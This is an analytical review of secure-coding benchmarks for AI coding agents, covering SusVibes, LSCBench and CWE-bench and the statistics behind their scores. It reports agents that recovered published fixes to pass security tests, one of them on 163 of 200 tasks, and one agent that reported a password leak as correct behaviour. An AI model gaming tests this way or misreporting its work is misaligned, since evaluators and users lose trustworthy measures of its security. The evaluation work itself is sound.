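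Endor later found a mistake in its rule for deciding whether code had passed, which Compagna (2026) describes in *Recall, not reasoning*. The rule compared the number of failed tests with the number expected to fail, without checking which tests had failed. In one task from Pillow, an image library, the code passed because two tests failed and the rule allowed three, even though one of the two was the only security test. The rule also marked some code as failing when it had passed its security tests. Endor corrected the rule, checked again for recovered fixes and rescored the old runs. The score for Codex with GPT-5.4 rose from 17.3% to 21.8%, a gain of eight tasks.

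### Agents that recovered an existing fix

The repair behind each SusVibes task is public, so an agent that recovers it can pass the security tests without working out how to write the code safely. The League forbids this. It checks each agent's record for signs of it, uses a language model to judge the suspicious cases, and counts confirmed cases as failures.

SWE-Agent with Claude Opus 4.6 at first scored 64.0% on security, far above anything in the original study. After Endor confirmed that the agent had recovered the fix on 163 of the 200 tasks, its score fell to 1.5%. Compagna describes this as a 42-fold distortion.

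The 64.0% was clearly wrong, but 1.5% isn't a fair measure of the agent's ability either. The 1.5% is three successes out of 200 attempts, but only 37 of those attempts were honest. Three out of 37 is 8%, close to the 8.4% that the same model scored in Claude Code and the 7.8% it scored in Cursor. The 37 tasks aren't a random sample, but 8% is probably a better estimate of how often this agent wrote secure code by itself.

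Stricter instructions and controls greatly reduced the open rule-breaking, but memorization is harder to control. In the June review, fixes memorized in training made up 137 of the 182 confirmed cases. The strongest evidence was long comments copied word for word, or a CVE number that appeared nowhere in the task.

How the League treats these cases decides which agent comes first:

| Treatment of memorized fixes | Fable 5.1 | Opus 5 |
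|---|---|---|
| Count them as successes | 41.3% | 46.4% |
| Leave those attempts out | about 40% | about 40% |
| Count them as failures (League rule) | 37.4% | 32.4% |

The top and bottom rows come from *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot* (Compagna, 2026). The middle row is an estimate that excludes attempts whose working code lost credit (12 for Fable 5.1 and 33 for Opus 5). By this estimate the two models are level, and Fable 5.1's official 5-point lead mostly reflects how often Opus 5 relied on memory.

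None of the three rules is obviously right. A programmer who remembers a known repair is doing nothing wrong, as Compagna acknowledges, and a user of that project would get secure code. But the memory wouldn't help with a new feature that nobody has repaired yet, which is what the benchmark is meant to represent. Recall can also be hard to separate from independent work. In 12 of Fable 5.1's 17 confirmed cases, the model recalled the structure of the original fix but wrote it differently.

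### Why BaxBench scores are so much higher

On BaxBench's leaderboard in April 2026, Claude Opus 4.5 in thinking mode had a correct-and-secure rate of 56.1% with no security reminder in the prompt. The same model scored 10.1% in Claude Code on the League's tasks, even though that prompt included a general security reminder.

Most of this gap comes from insecure code rather than code that doesn't work. Opus 4.5 produced working code on 69.8% of the League's tasks, but only about one in seven of those solutions was secure. On BaxBench, 56.1% of all its programs both worked and were secure, so at least 56% of its working programs were secure.

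Compagna attributes the gap to the difficulty of fitting code into a large existing project, where the safe choice often depends on code elsewhere. One League task involved an error log in Home Assistant, a program for controlling household devices. The old code let anyone on the network read the log. To avoid this, an agent had to discover that the web server skips its login check for files served in a certain way. Fable 5.1 read the login and file-handling code before its first edit, and it was the only agent on the League to solve the task.

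Having to edit several files explains only a small part of the low success rate. In Zhao and colleagues' revised results, SWE-Agent with Claude Sonnet 4 wrote correct and secure code on only 20 of the 130 tasks (15.4%) that needed changes to one file, and on 2 of the other 56.

Naming the flaw in the prompt also helps less in SusVibes than in BaxBench. On BaxBench, Opus 4.5's score rose from 56.1% to 68.6% when the prompt named the possible vulnerabilities. When Zhao and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4 the exact CWE on SusVibes, its score rose from 11.8% to 15.1%, a gain of six tasks. When the model chose the likely CWEs itself, it scored 14.5%, but its share of working code fell from 57.0% to 50.0%. The models and starting prompts differ, so this isn't a clean comparison, but it suggests that many SusVibes failures come from difficulty applying a defence in a particular project rather than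 from overlooking security.

Task selection probably matters most. BaxBench starts from ordinary web services, and models already avoid some of the flaws it tests for, such as SQL injection, most of the time. SusVibes includes a feature only if human developers got its security wrong at least once, so agents are likely to fail more often on it than on the features developers request every day.

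## LSCBench: the same vulnerability at three sizes of task

Each SusVibes task removes one feature from one project, so it is hard to tell whether agents fail because they have a lot of code to write or because the flaw is easy to miss. LSCBench, which researchers from the National University of Singapore and Alibaba released in October 2026, varies the amount of code while keeping the vulnerability the same. It poses each of 150 real vulnerabilities as three tasks of different sizes. The resulting 450 tasks cover seven languages and 24 CWEs and do not mention security.

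### One mount command, three tasks

One vulnerability comes from a Java application that attaches storage to a server by running the system's `mount` command with stored settings, such as the source path. If the program joins the settings into a line of text and gives it to a shell, a stored path like `/data; echo hello` makes the shell run a second command, `echo hello`. Passing the settings as separate arguments avoids this because no shell reads them.

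In the function task, the agent fills in the method that builds and runs the command. In the file task it writes the whole class, and in the repository task it rebuilds the package that contains the class. All three specifications state what the command must do but not how to start it. When six models attempted the file task, four passed the arguments as a list. The other two, Qwen3.8-Max and Kimi-K3, built a command string for the shell, and their code passed all the functional tests even though it contained the vulnerability.

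| Task size | What the agent writes | Median lines removed | Mean lines removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function | The functions that the repair changed | 94 | 155 |
| File | The files that contain them | 480 | 1,782 |
| Repository | Those files and source code around them | 2,480 | 4,120 |

The repository task removes the entire project only if the project has fewer than 8,000 lines, which is true of 68 of the 150. It removes part of the source code for most of the others. In nine cases it removes only the repaired files, so the file and repository tasks cover the same code.

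### How the researchers chose hard cases

Five security experts built 35 of the cases, all in Java, from vulnerabilities in their companies' own software. The other 115 come from *CVE-Factory* (2026), which recreates vulnerable software from CVE entries. Wu and colleagues gave each eligible CVE a difficulty score:

D = (files percentile + lines percentile + repository percentile) / 3

The percentiles rank each repair by the number of files it touches, the number of lines it changes and the size of the project. A repair at the 90th percentile for files, the 80th for lines and the 40th for project size scores 70. The reasoning is that a larger repair is harder to get right, and that in a larger project the agent may overlook security while getting everything else to work.

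The researchers drew 226 of the 536 eligible CVEs, taking the highest-scoring ones in each language while covering every CWE. From those that remained after testing, the experts chose the final set, balancing the languages and favouring the most severe types of flaw. The Java cases never received a difficulty score.

The score predicts difficulty from size and was set before any agent had tried the tasks. Two of its three parts measure the size of the repair, so repair size counts double. The third part is meant to reflect how much code the agent must reconstruct, but because of the 8,000-line limit, a project of a million lines doesn't necessarily require the agent to write more code than one of 10,000.

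The best agent's result of 25% correct and secure comes from tasks that don't represent ordinary work. Each task centres on code where a developer once made a dangerous mistake, and the selection favoured large repairs, large projects and severe flaws. Agents probably do better on everyday requests, but LSCBench doesn't measure how much better.

### Control runs

An earlier check caught tests that could be satisfied by comments. In the final checks, the project with its real repair had to pass both sets of tests, and the project with its code still missing had to fail both. The repaired version passed on all 762 tasks that got this far, and the unfinished version failed both sets on 754. Most of the eight exceptions were file tasks in which the service couldn't start, so the attacks had no target and the security tests passed. The researchers dropped the seven vulnerabilities involved.

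In LSCBench, the functional and security tests must also reach the program by the same route, such as the same web address, so an agent that blocks the attacks by disabling that route fails the functional tests too. Only 40 of the 2,700 attempts (1.5%) passed the security tests without passing the functional ones, compared with 22% for GPT-5 without a harness on SecRepoBench.

One of the tested models, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max, drafted the benchmark's specifications and helped to write its tests. Wu and colleagues see no sign that this gave the model an advantage, because it ranked in the middle. That is weak evidence, since it might otherwise have ranked lower.

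### Working code with the old vulnerability

GPT-5.6-Sol ran in Codex and the other five models in Claude Code. Each attempted every task once:

| Agent | Working | Correct and secure | Secure share of working code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 91.1% | 25.1% | 27.6% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 89.1% | 24.7% | 27.7% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 89.3% | 22.0% | 24.6% |
| GLM-5.3 | 87.1% | 21.3% | 24.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 73.6% | 18.0% | 24.5% |
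| Kimi-K3 | 91.3% | 16.4% | 18.0% |

Kimi-K3 produced working code most often and secure code least often. DeepSeek-V4-Pro also scored low, but because more of its code didn't work. The code that did work was secure as often as GLM-5.3's.

Claude Fable 5 secured 113 tasks and GPT-5.6-Sol secured 111. Both secured 62 of these, so 51 were secure only for Fable 5 and 49 only for GPT-5.6-Sol. McNemar's test gives (|51 − 49| − 1)²/100 = 0.01, well below the 3.84 needed for significance, so the two are statistically tied.

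### Larger tasks were no less secure

| | Function | File | Repository |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working, average of six agents | 93.2% | 87.8% | 79.8% |
| Correct and secure, average of six agents | 21.7% | 19.4% | 22.7% |
| Correct and secure, GPT-5.6-Sol | 20.0% | 23.3% | 30.7% |
| Correct and secure, GLM-5.3 | 24.7% | 17.3% | 22.0% |
| Correct and secure, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 22.7% | 15.3% | 16.0% |

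As the tasks grew, agents produced working code less often, but the average correct-and-secure rate barely changed. In Wu and colleagues' results, this rate fell from function to repository tasks for Qwen3.8-Max (by 1.4 points), GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, although they write that it was flat or rising for every model. DeepSeek's rate seems to have fallen because more of its code didn't work. On the 75 vulnerabilities for which it produced working code at every size, its secure rate was 24.0% for functions and 26.7% for repositories.

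The largest change in the other direction is GPT-5.6-Sol's rise from 30 secure tasks to 46. It secured 12 vulnerabilities at every size, so its function and repository results can differ on at most 30 + 46 − 2 × 12 = 52 vulnerabilities. McNemar's statistic is therefore at least (16 − 1)²/52 = 4.3, just above the threshold. But the most extreme change among six agents will fairly often pass that threshold by chance, so a repeat run is needed to check the rise.

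Task size predicts whether code will work. In *BC-Bench* (2026), which tests coding in a specialised language for business software, success fell by more than 20 points when a task required changes to more than one file. *What Makes Software Issue Resolution Tasks Difficult for Agents?* (2026) also found that features of the repair, the project and the request predict success at fixing ordinary bugs. But the LSCBench results suggest that the amount of code to write poorly predicts how hard a security flaw is to avoid.

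The size of the repair could still matter. LSCBench's three versions of a task share the same repair, so comparing them can't test the two parts of the difficulty score that describe the repair. In SusVibes, Claude Sonnet 4 did much worse on tasks that required changes to several files. Comparing LSCBench vulnerabilities with high and low difficulty scores would test the effect of repair size more directly.

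Taking more turns wasn't associated with better security either. Claude Fable 5 took the fewest turns per task, while Qwen3.8-Max, GLM-5.3 and Kimi-K3 took about twice as many and secured fewer tasks.

### Do agents copy the mistakes around them?

Wu and colleagues suggest that an agent filling a gap in existing code tends to reproduce the original code because the surrounding code was written to fit it, while an agent building a whole module chooses its own structure and its own checks. This could explain why GPT-5.6-Sol did best on repository tasks, but not why three models did worst on file tasks. For file tasks, the researchers suggest that the agent had neither the original function's structure to follow nor the freedom to design the module. These explanations treat the original structure as harmful in one comparison and helpful in the other, so they could fit almost any result.

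A better test would keep the task the same and change only the security of similar code nearby. Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) did this a month later in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*. They removed code from five C and C++ projects at the sites of 20 known memory flaws, and prepared two versions of each project. Only one version included the necessary safety check in similar code elsewhere. Each agent attempted each version five times.

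GPT-5.6 Sol wrote secure code in 91% of attempts when the similar code was secure and in 42% when it wasn't. All five agents did worse with the insecure version, by an average of 35 points. GPT-5.6 Sol's 49-point gap is much too large to be noise, because the total error is at most about 15 points even if all five attempts at a task always end the same way.

The surrounding code had a much smaller effect when it was unrelated to the task. Sun and colleagues also had three agents write new web services in a folder that already held unrelated services. Compared with an empty folder, insecure services lowered the correct-and-secure rate by an average of 3.4 points, and secure ones raised it by 4.4. For a single agent, changes of that size could be noise.

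So surrounding code can strongly affect security, as Wu and colleagues propose, but this doesn't establish that it caused the differences between task sizes in LSCBench. Establishing that would require running LSCBench's function and repository tasks several times each, with the surrounding code made more or less secure. If surrounding code explains the differences, changing its security should affect the function tasks more than the repository tasks.

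Memorization may also contribute to the failures. The LSCBench experts read 20 failed attempts by each model and found that GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude Fable 5 often reproduced the project's original code, including the vulnerability. Memorization can therefore lower scores in LSCBench, whereas it raised them in the Agent Security League, where models had memorized repairs.

### Local checks and unstated policies

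Wu and colleagues group the 24 CWEs into eight families according to what the defence has to do. These are the results for all six agents together:

| Family | Vulnerabilities | Working | Correct and secure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory safety | 24 | 77.5% | 34.3% |
| Path and file handling | 24 | 89.4% | 24.3% |
| Injection | 40 | 86.4% | 23.9% |
| Deserialization | 7 | 96.8% | 19.0% |
| Access control | 24 | 91.7% | 18.3% |
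| Input validation and limits | 16 | 85.4% | 14.6% |
| Server-side request forgery | 7 | 89.7% | 2.4% |
| Information exposure | 8 | 88.2% | 0.7% |

Deserialization flaws arise when a program turns untrusted data back into objects, as in the YAML importer that Kimi-K3 wrote. In server-side request forgery, an attacker makes a server fetch something it shouldn't, such as a private file.

Agents had the most trouble writing working code for the memory-safety tasks, yet they secured those tasks most often. Wu and colleagues argue that memory safety depends on local checks, which a careful programmer includes anyway. One task, from the image library libheif, needed a loop that follows a list of references from one image to another. The vulnerable version crashed when the list was empty. Five of the six models handled an empty list without being prompted to, but GPT-5.6-Sol's code crashed in the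 same way as the original.

For the rows at the bottom of the table, the defence is usually a policy that the specification never states. For example, LocalAI, a program for running AI models, loads files from addresses that users supply. An address beginning with `file://` makes the server read its own disk, so the actual fix blocks any file outside the models folder. All six tested models wrote code that would read any file, including the machine's list of user accounts.

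Another task came from syft, a tool that lists the components of a piece of software. The agent had to define settings that included a password. All six models labelled the password field like the fields around it, so the tool printed the password in its reports. Claude Fable 5 checked that these settings appeared in the output and reported this as correct behaviour.

Some of these failures may not show poor security judgement. The LocalAI specification left open which files the server should read. A developer who noticed this could ask, but the agents could not because the researchers had turned off their interactive tools. Still, refusing to serve system files would have been the safer guess.

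The distinction between checks and policies explains the two ends of the table better than the middle. Agents avoided code injection in only 4.9% of attempts (8 of 162), although they did fairly well on the injection family as a whole. They avoided missing authentication, which depends on a policy about who may act, in 33.3% of attempts, close to the average for memory safety. The 33.3% figure comes from only two vulnerabilities.

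Many of the results for single agents rest on just as little data. Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6-Sol and Qwen3.8-Max each scored 5% on server-side request forgery, which is one task out of 21, and the other three agents scored zero. Fable 5 had the only success in 144 attempts on information exposure. Those attempts cover eight vulnerabilities, and an agent that fails on eight independent vulnerabilities could still have a true success rate of 31%.

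Memory safety ranked first for every agent, and the same two families ranked last. But memory safety's pooled rate of 34.3% could have a total error of nearly 10 points, because it is based on 24 vulnerabilities. The differences among path handling, injection, deserialization and access control are much smaller than that, so their order is weak evidence of real differences.

The comparison of languages has the same problem, and the mix of vulnerabilities also differs between languages. Agents secured 30% of the C tasks and 10% of the PHP tasks, but about three-quarters of the C tasks involve memory safety and none of the PHP tasks do.

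### Is it rare to secure a flaw at all three sizes?

Claude Fable 5 secured only 18 of the 150 vulnerabilities, or 12%, at all three sizes, and the other agents fewer. Wu and colleagues conclude that securing a flaw at one size rarely carries over to the other two. The counts don't support this:

| Agent | Secure at 0, 1, 2 and 3 sizes | Secure share of all tasks | Secure share given success at another size |
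|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 93, 19, 20, 18 | 25% | 65% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 87, 27, 24, 12 | 25% | 54% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 94, 25, 19, 12 | 22% | 56% |
| GLM-5.3 | 98, 19, 22, 11 | 21% | 57% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 103, 23, 14, 10 | 18% | 54% |
| Kimi-K3 | 103, 23, 21, 3 | 16% | 41% |

The last column is calculated from the counts. Each of Fable 5's 113 secure tasks has two companion tasks about the same vulnerability, which makes 226 companions. Of these, 20 × 2 + 18 × 6 = 148 were also secure, or 65%. Every agent was more than twice as likely to succeed at one size if it had succeeded at another. Fable 5 secured all three tasks for 18 vulnerabilities. If results on the three tasks were unrelated, it would have done so for only two or three, about 1.6% of the vulnerabilities.

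The 12% is low partly because three successes in a row are hard to get. An agent with an even chance on each of three tasks passes all three only one time in eight, even if their size makes no difference. Suppose Fable 5 always writes secure code for 12 of the vulnerabilities, never does for 86, and has an even chance at every size for the other 52:

| Sizes secured | Observed | Expected if size makes no difference |
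|---|---|---|
| None | 93 | 92.5 |
| One | 19 | 19.5 |
| Two | 20 | 19.5 |
| Three | 18 | 18.5 |

The close match doesn't prove this explanation, because the numbers 12, 86 and 52 were chosen to fit. The results would look the same if Fable 5 always repeated its result on a given task and task size decided the outcome for the 39 vulnerabilities with mixed results. One run per task isn't enough to distinguish run-to-run noise from a real effect of size.

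Other coding tasks give a rough idea of how much of this variation could be noise. *Continue or Restart?* (2026) found that repeated attempts at fixing the same bug had an intraclass correlation of at least 0.71. For Fable 5, the correlation between different sizes of the same LSCBench task is 0.54. If repeated security attempts had a correlation of 0.71, noise alone would produce mixed results on about 25 vulnerabilities, or nearly two-thirds of the 39. Security results may be more or less repeatable than bug fixing. Finding out would require running some tasks several times at the same size.

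The correlation of 0.54 also makes the headline score less precise. With three related tasks per vulnerability, the score's variance is 1 + 2 × 0.54 = 2.08 times what it would be if the tasks were independent, so the 450 tasks give about the same precision as 216 independent ones. Fable 5's score of 25.1% has a total standard error of 2.9 points, which gives a 95% margin of about 6 points either way.

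Single runs also make it harder to compare models. Together, the six models secured 198 of the tasks (44%), counting any task that at least one of them secured. That is far more than any one model secured. Wu and colleagues infer that different models avoid different flaws and that combining them would help. But running one model several times also increases the number of tasks it secures at least once. If the figures of 12, 86 and 52 above were right, six runs of Fable 5 alone would bring that number to about 42% of the tasks.

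### A one-sentence reminder

Wu and colleagues ran four of the agents again and added one sentence to every task, asking the agents to make the code work "while also being secure and free of any plausible vulnerabilities".

| Agent | Working, before and after | Correct and secure, before and after | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 89.1% → 87.6% | 24.7% → 46.2% | 21.5 |
| GLM-5.3 | 87.1% → 87.6% | 21.3% → 38.2% | 16.9 |
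| Qwen3.8-Max | 89.3% → 91.8% | 22.0% → 37.6% | 15.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 73.6% → 70.4% | 18.0% → 19.1% | 1.1 |

Run-to-run noise in the difference between two runs of 450 tasks is at most √(2 × 0.25/450), or 3.3 points. The three large gains are well above that, but DeepSeek's could easily be noise. The reminder also made more difference than the choice of model did in the main results, where the best and worst agents were less than 9 points apart. The experiment didn't include Claude Fable 5 or Kimi-K3, so it is unclear which agent would score highest with the reminder.

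Even with the reminder, the agents failed most tasks. The three agents that improved reached about 50% on memory safety, path handling and deserialization, but stayed near the bottom on information exposure and server-side request forgery. Wu and colleagues take this as a sign that models still lack knowledge of secure coding. The models may instead have the knowledge but fail to recognize where it applies.

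Guo, Patir and colleagues (2026), in *PRECEPT*, found evidence for this on small Python tasks, using the model Qwen3.6 in three harnesses. A one-line reminder barely changed the share of attempts that produced working but vulnerable code:

| Guidance in the prompt | Working but vulnerable |
|---|---|
| None | 27.5% |
| One-line security reminder | 25.3% |
| All 218 OWASP secure coding principles | 24.2% |
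| Only the relevant principles | 23.3% |
| The relevant principle, restated for this kind of code | 16.7% |
| What this task's code must check | 6.9% |

Only the last two reductions were statistically clear. The same agents repaired 86% of their vulnerabilities after seeing the failed security tests, so they could usually write the safe version. Sun and colleagues similarly found that three agents, when asked to look for bugs in vulnerable code they had just written, identified the flaw 64 to 76% of the time. This doesn't show how well such a review would work in practice, because the researchers didn't ask the agents to review secure code and so couldn't count false alarms.

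General security reminders help much more in some studies than in others. In *Broken by Default* (2026), which tested older models such as GPT-4o, security instructions lowered the average share of vulnerable programs only from 64.8% to 60.8%. In *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* (2026), a longer paragraph of security requirements cut reported flaws by about a third across 400 generated web applications. The studies used different models, tasks and ways of finding flaws, so they can't show whether newer models respond better.

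LSCBench's headline scores come from prompts without a reminder, while the Agent Security League's prompt includes one. Claude Fable 5's scores of 25.1% on LSCBench and 19.6% in the League are therefore weak evidence about which benchmark has the harder flaws.

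## CWE-bench: four attempts at finding and repairing hidden flaws

The agents in LSCBench had to write new code. *CWE-bench* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues, 2026) instead gives an agent an existing project with a hidden security flaw to find and repair. BountyBench also tested repair, but its agents always received a description of the flaw. The best agent on CWE-bench succeeds in 67% of attempts, compared with a top score of 25% on LSCBench.

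Collinear AI, which created the benchmark, sells evaluations and training data to AI developers, so it benefits when a test exposes weaknesses they will pay to fix. At its launch in September 2026, the benchmark had 100 tasks covering 54 CWEs, and the top score was 47% (Collinear AI, 2026). The current version, announced in November in *CWE-bench v2* (Gonzalez, 2026), has 250 tasks covering 185 CWEs in eight languages. Scores from the two versions aren't comparable because both the tasks and the models have changed.

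### A flaw planted in a known project

The designers take a real open-source project and plant a vulnerability in it. The agent receives the project and its threat model, which describes the kinds of attack the software must withstand. Nobody tells the agent what type of flaw to look for, where it is or how many places in the code have it. Each attempt lasts up to an hour, and if time runs out, the grader tests whatever the agent has done.

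To pass, the repaired project must block the attack and still do everything it did before. A partial repair gets no credit. One launch task involved cancelling access tokens, the codes that keep a user logged in. Three of four leading agents failed it because they fixed the code listed in the public record of the vulnerability but missed another path that the designers had added.

Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues sort the tasks into ten classes of 17 to 40 tasks, such as "information exposure and logging". The classes include 694 of the 956 active entries in the CWE catalogue and exclude areas such as hardware design and code quality. CWE-bench covers about a quarter of those 694, which is broader coverage than any earlier benchmark in this series. However, it averages only 1.4 tasks for each CWE it covers, so a score for a single CWE would mean almost nothing.

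### Checking the graders

A program grades each attempt by running attacks and functional tests on the repaired project. To find mistakes in these grading programs, the researchers had three language models review the patches separately and took the majority verdict. Each model could read the code, build the project and run its tests. It accepted a patch only if it closed the flaw, kept normal behaviour, stopped variants of the attack, did not tamper with the grading and produced software that builds and runs.

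When the judges and the program disagreed, the researchers read the patch themselves. If the program had rejected a valid repair, they replaced the faulty check with one that tested behaviour. If it had accepted an incomplete repair, they added more attacks.

After these corrections, the two kinds of grader agreed on 93.9% of 5,280 attempts in an earlier evaluation with 120 tasks. In 200 of the 320 disagreements, the program accepted a patch that the judges rejected, perhaps often because the judges also considered attacks that the program didn't try. If the judges were always right, the overall success rate would be 56.4% instead of 58.0%. This difference is small, but it could change the order of agents whose scores are close.

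The judges could run the grading program and see its result, so their opinions weren't independent of it, and their agreement with it is less reassuring than it looks. A review of disagreements also can't catch a bad patch that both the judges and the program accepted.

### Held-out tasks and remembered code

A public benchmark can end up in the training data of later models. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) gives this and flawed tests as reasons for dropping that set of 500 GitHub issues. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues therefore released only 100 of their tasks and kept 150 private. Developers can ask to have an agent tested on the private tasks.

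The two sets rank the eleven tested agents similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.82 (1 would mean an identical order). An agent's two scores differ by 2.7 points on average. Chance alone could easily produce that gap, because with 100 tasks in one set and 150 in the other, the difference has a standard error of about 5 points.

This agreement is mainly useful as a baseline. The public tasks were too new for these models to have trained on them, so a large gap was unlikely. If a later model scored, say, 15 points higher on the public tasks than on the private ones, that would be reason to suspect it had trained on the public ones. The researchers also published 4,400 attempts at the public tasks, including the agents' patches. These let anyone recompute the public scores, but later models could also train on them, which makes the private tasks more necessary.

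Comparing the public and private scores can't show whether agents benefit from remembering the original projects. Both sets of tasks use open-source software that models have probably seen in training. An agent that remembers the original version of a function the designers tampered with could put the old code back. This would help equally on both sets, so the scores would still match.

Memorization of this kind is a concern in repair tasks. *PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how closely agents' repairs of known C and C++ flaws resembled the developers' own. On average, 25% of the patches were extremely similar. In one, Codex added the same boundary check as the developers, in the same place, with a slightly different error message. Similarity doesn't prove memorization, since a simple flaw may have only one obvious repair. But agents produced more close matches than the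 same models did without a harness, possibly because an agent sees more of the surrounding code, which could trigger recall of the original patch.

PatchBench moves old flaws into newer versions of a project and alters the surrounding code, so that a remembered patch no longer fits exactly. A published fix is similarly insufficient for CWE-bench's planted flaws, as the access-token task showed. The researchers could compare successful patches with the code as it was before they tampered with it, to find out how much remembering the original helps.

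### What four attempts show

Every agent attempted every task four times. This is one of the few sources of evidence on how consistently agents do security work:

| Agent | Never passed | Mixed results | Passed all four | pass@4 | pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 52 tasks | 66 tasks | 132 tasks | 79.2% | 52.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 68 tasks | 44 tasks | 138 tasks | 72.8% | 55.2% |
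| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 66 tasks | 92 tasks | 92 tasks | 73.6% | 36.8% |

Opus 5.5 also leads on pass@1, with 67.1% to GPT-6 Astra's 64.2%. It solves more tasks at least once, but GPT-6 Astra solves slightly more tasks four times out of four.

DeepSeek V4.1 Flash is the clearest example of why the choice of metric matters. It is level with GPT-6 Astra on pass@4, but GPT-6 Astra leads by 46 tasks on pass^4. Of the tasks each agent solved at least once, GPT-6 Astra solved 76% on all four attempts and DeepSeek solved 50%. The 46-task gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. Even if no task had been passed four times by both agents, McNemar's statistic would be (46 − 1)²/230 = 8.8, above the 3.84 threshold.

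The share of tasks with mixed results ranges from 18% for GPT-6 Astra to 37% for DeepSeek. In Bjarnason and colleagues' study of ordinary coding, it was 27% and 37% over five attempts. Finding and repairing flaws therefore looks about as random as other work by coding agents, although the two studies used different models and numbers of attempts.

Pass@4 suits a security team that already has a working attack to test repairs against and can retry if a repair fails. Someone who ships the first result should use pass@1, or pass^4 if the agent will audit every new release.

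Most people who order an audit don't know what the flaw is, so they can't tell which of four attempts found it. But unlike someone who asks for a new feature, they can apply the repairs from all four attempts. One attempt may fix the login page and another the file upload, and the project can often keep both repairs. A user might get close to the pass@4 rate this way, or exceed it if two partial repairs add up to a complete one. But the repairs could also conflict or break something, and somebody has to review four times as many changes. CWE-bench doesn't test combined patches.

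### Difficulty measured from results

LSCBench predicted difficulty from the size of the repair. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues estimate it afterwards, from how often agents failed. They use a Rasch model, a method from educational testing that gives each agent an ability θ and each task a difficulty b. The chance of success on one attempt is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

When an agent's ability equals a task's difficulty, its chance of success is 50%. The agents fall into three groups in the fitted model. On a task of median difficulty, the model predicts success 77% of the time for the top group (Opus 5.5, Muse Wonder, Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Astra), 61% for the middle group and 42% for the bottom group. The top group's odds of success are therefore about 4.6 times the bottom group's on every task. On a harder task where a bottom-group agent has a 10% chance of success, a top-group agent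 has about a 34% chance.

The model also estimates that 66 of the 250 tasks (uncertainty range 48 to 78) are too hard for even the strongest agent to solve half the time.

One limitation of the model is its assumption that the same tasks are hard for every agent. Under this assumption, a more able agent has a better chance on every task, so it should lead on both pass@4 and pass^4. But DeepSeek, which is in the middle group, ties with GPT-6 Astra, which is in the top group, on pass@4. A single ability number can't describe an agent that solves many tasks but does so unreliably.

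### Are the leaders really ahead?

The top four agents are within 2.9 points of each other on pass@1. With 250 tasks, each score has a total standard error of about 2.5 points, or slightly more for GPT-6 Astra. A comparison that doesn't pair the tasks gives Opus 5.5's lead over GPT-6 Astra a standard error of nearly 4 points, so the lead could easily be chance.

The four attempts let us separate the two sources of error. Based on the number of mixed tasks, run-to-run noise contributes only about 1.1 points to the error in the lead, so Opus 5.5 is probably better on these particular 250 tasks. If each agent had made only one attempt per task and the true lead were 2.9 points, GPT-6 Astra would have come out ahead about one time in ten.

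The lead is less certain to hold on other tasks. It would be significant in a paired test only if the total error were below 1.5 points, which leaves less than 1 point for error from task sampling. The sampling error is unlikely to be that small, because the two agents can solve quite different tasks. Opus 5.5 solved 33 tasks that GPT-6 Astra never did, and GPT-6 Astra solved 17 that Opus 5.5 never did.

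McNemar's test on the same counts gives (|33 − 17| − 1)²/50 = 4.5 for pass@4, so Opus 5.5's lead is narrowly significant before any correction for the 55 possible pairs of agents. GPT-6 Astra's six-task lead on pass^4 would be significant only if there were no task that Opus 5.5 alone passed all four times. The evidence therefore favors Opus 5.5 for users who can retry, but neither agent for users who need every attempt to succeed.

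Adding tasks has already changed the rankings once. Grok 4.7 was in the top group in the earlier evaluation with 120 tasks, but it is in the middle group with 250. Changes to the tasks and graders may have contributed, but task-sampling error could also produce a shift like this.

Safety filters may affect the ranking too. Some AI providers block requests that look like hacking, even when the work is defensive. In Codex, a blocked request ended the attempt, which counted as a failure. In Claude Code, an older Claude model took over, and its result counted as the original model's. The researchers scored attempts this way because a paying user would get the same treatment. That is fair for choosing a product, but it means the scores don't compare the models' skill alone.

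It is much less certain which agent leads in each of the ten classes than which leads overall. A score of around 65% has a standard error of about 10 points in a class of 17 tasks and 6.5 points in a class of 40. In the smallest class, an agent would have to solve at least six tasks that its rival missed, and miss none that its rival solved, for the difference to be statistically significant under McNemar's test, which amounts to a lead of at least 35 points.

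Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues report that no single agent is best in every class or language. This would be true of almost any group of closely matched agents, since even an agent with a 50% chance of winning each class would win all ten only about once in a thousand tries. A company that mostly worries about one class, such as information exposure, would do better to test two or three of the leading agents on its own code than to pick the winner of that class.

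### Why 67% and 25% do not conflict

The headline scores of the two benchmarks differ partly because they come from different models. Opus 5.5 set the CWE-bench record, while the older Claude Fable 5 has the top score on LSCBench. Two models, GLM-5.3 and Qwen3.8-Max, were tested on both. On CWE-bench they are in the bottom group, with a predicted success rate of 42% on a task of median difficulty. On LSCBench, Wu and colleagues found that 21 to 22% of the two models' results were correct and secure. The gap for these models is about 20 points, half the gap between the headline scores.

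With a one-sentence security reminder, both models reached about 38% on LSCBench, close to the 42%. The near match doesn't mean much, because the tasks are very different and 42% is a prediction for a typical task, not an average score. But the match is consistent with the main difference between the benchmarks, which is whether the agent is told to think about security.

An agent on CWE-bench, like one on BountyBench, knows that its job is to look for a flaw. It also has a threat model that indicates which attacks matter. LSCBench's requests include neither hint. In LSCBench's LocalAI task, all six agents let users read any file on the server. A threat model that listed those files as private would have supplied the policy missing from the request.

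The agents that Sun and colleagues tested could usually recognize a flaw they had just written. When asked to explain their choices, they gave following code elsewhere in the project as the reason in 76.5% of cases. An agent may therefore be able to recognize a dangerous pattern and still copy it when its task is to add a feature that fits the existing code.

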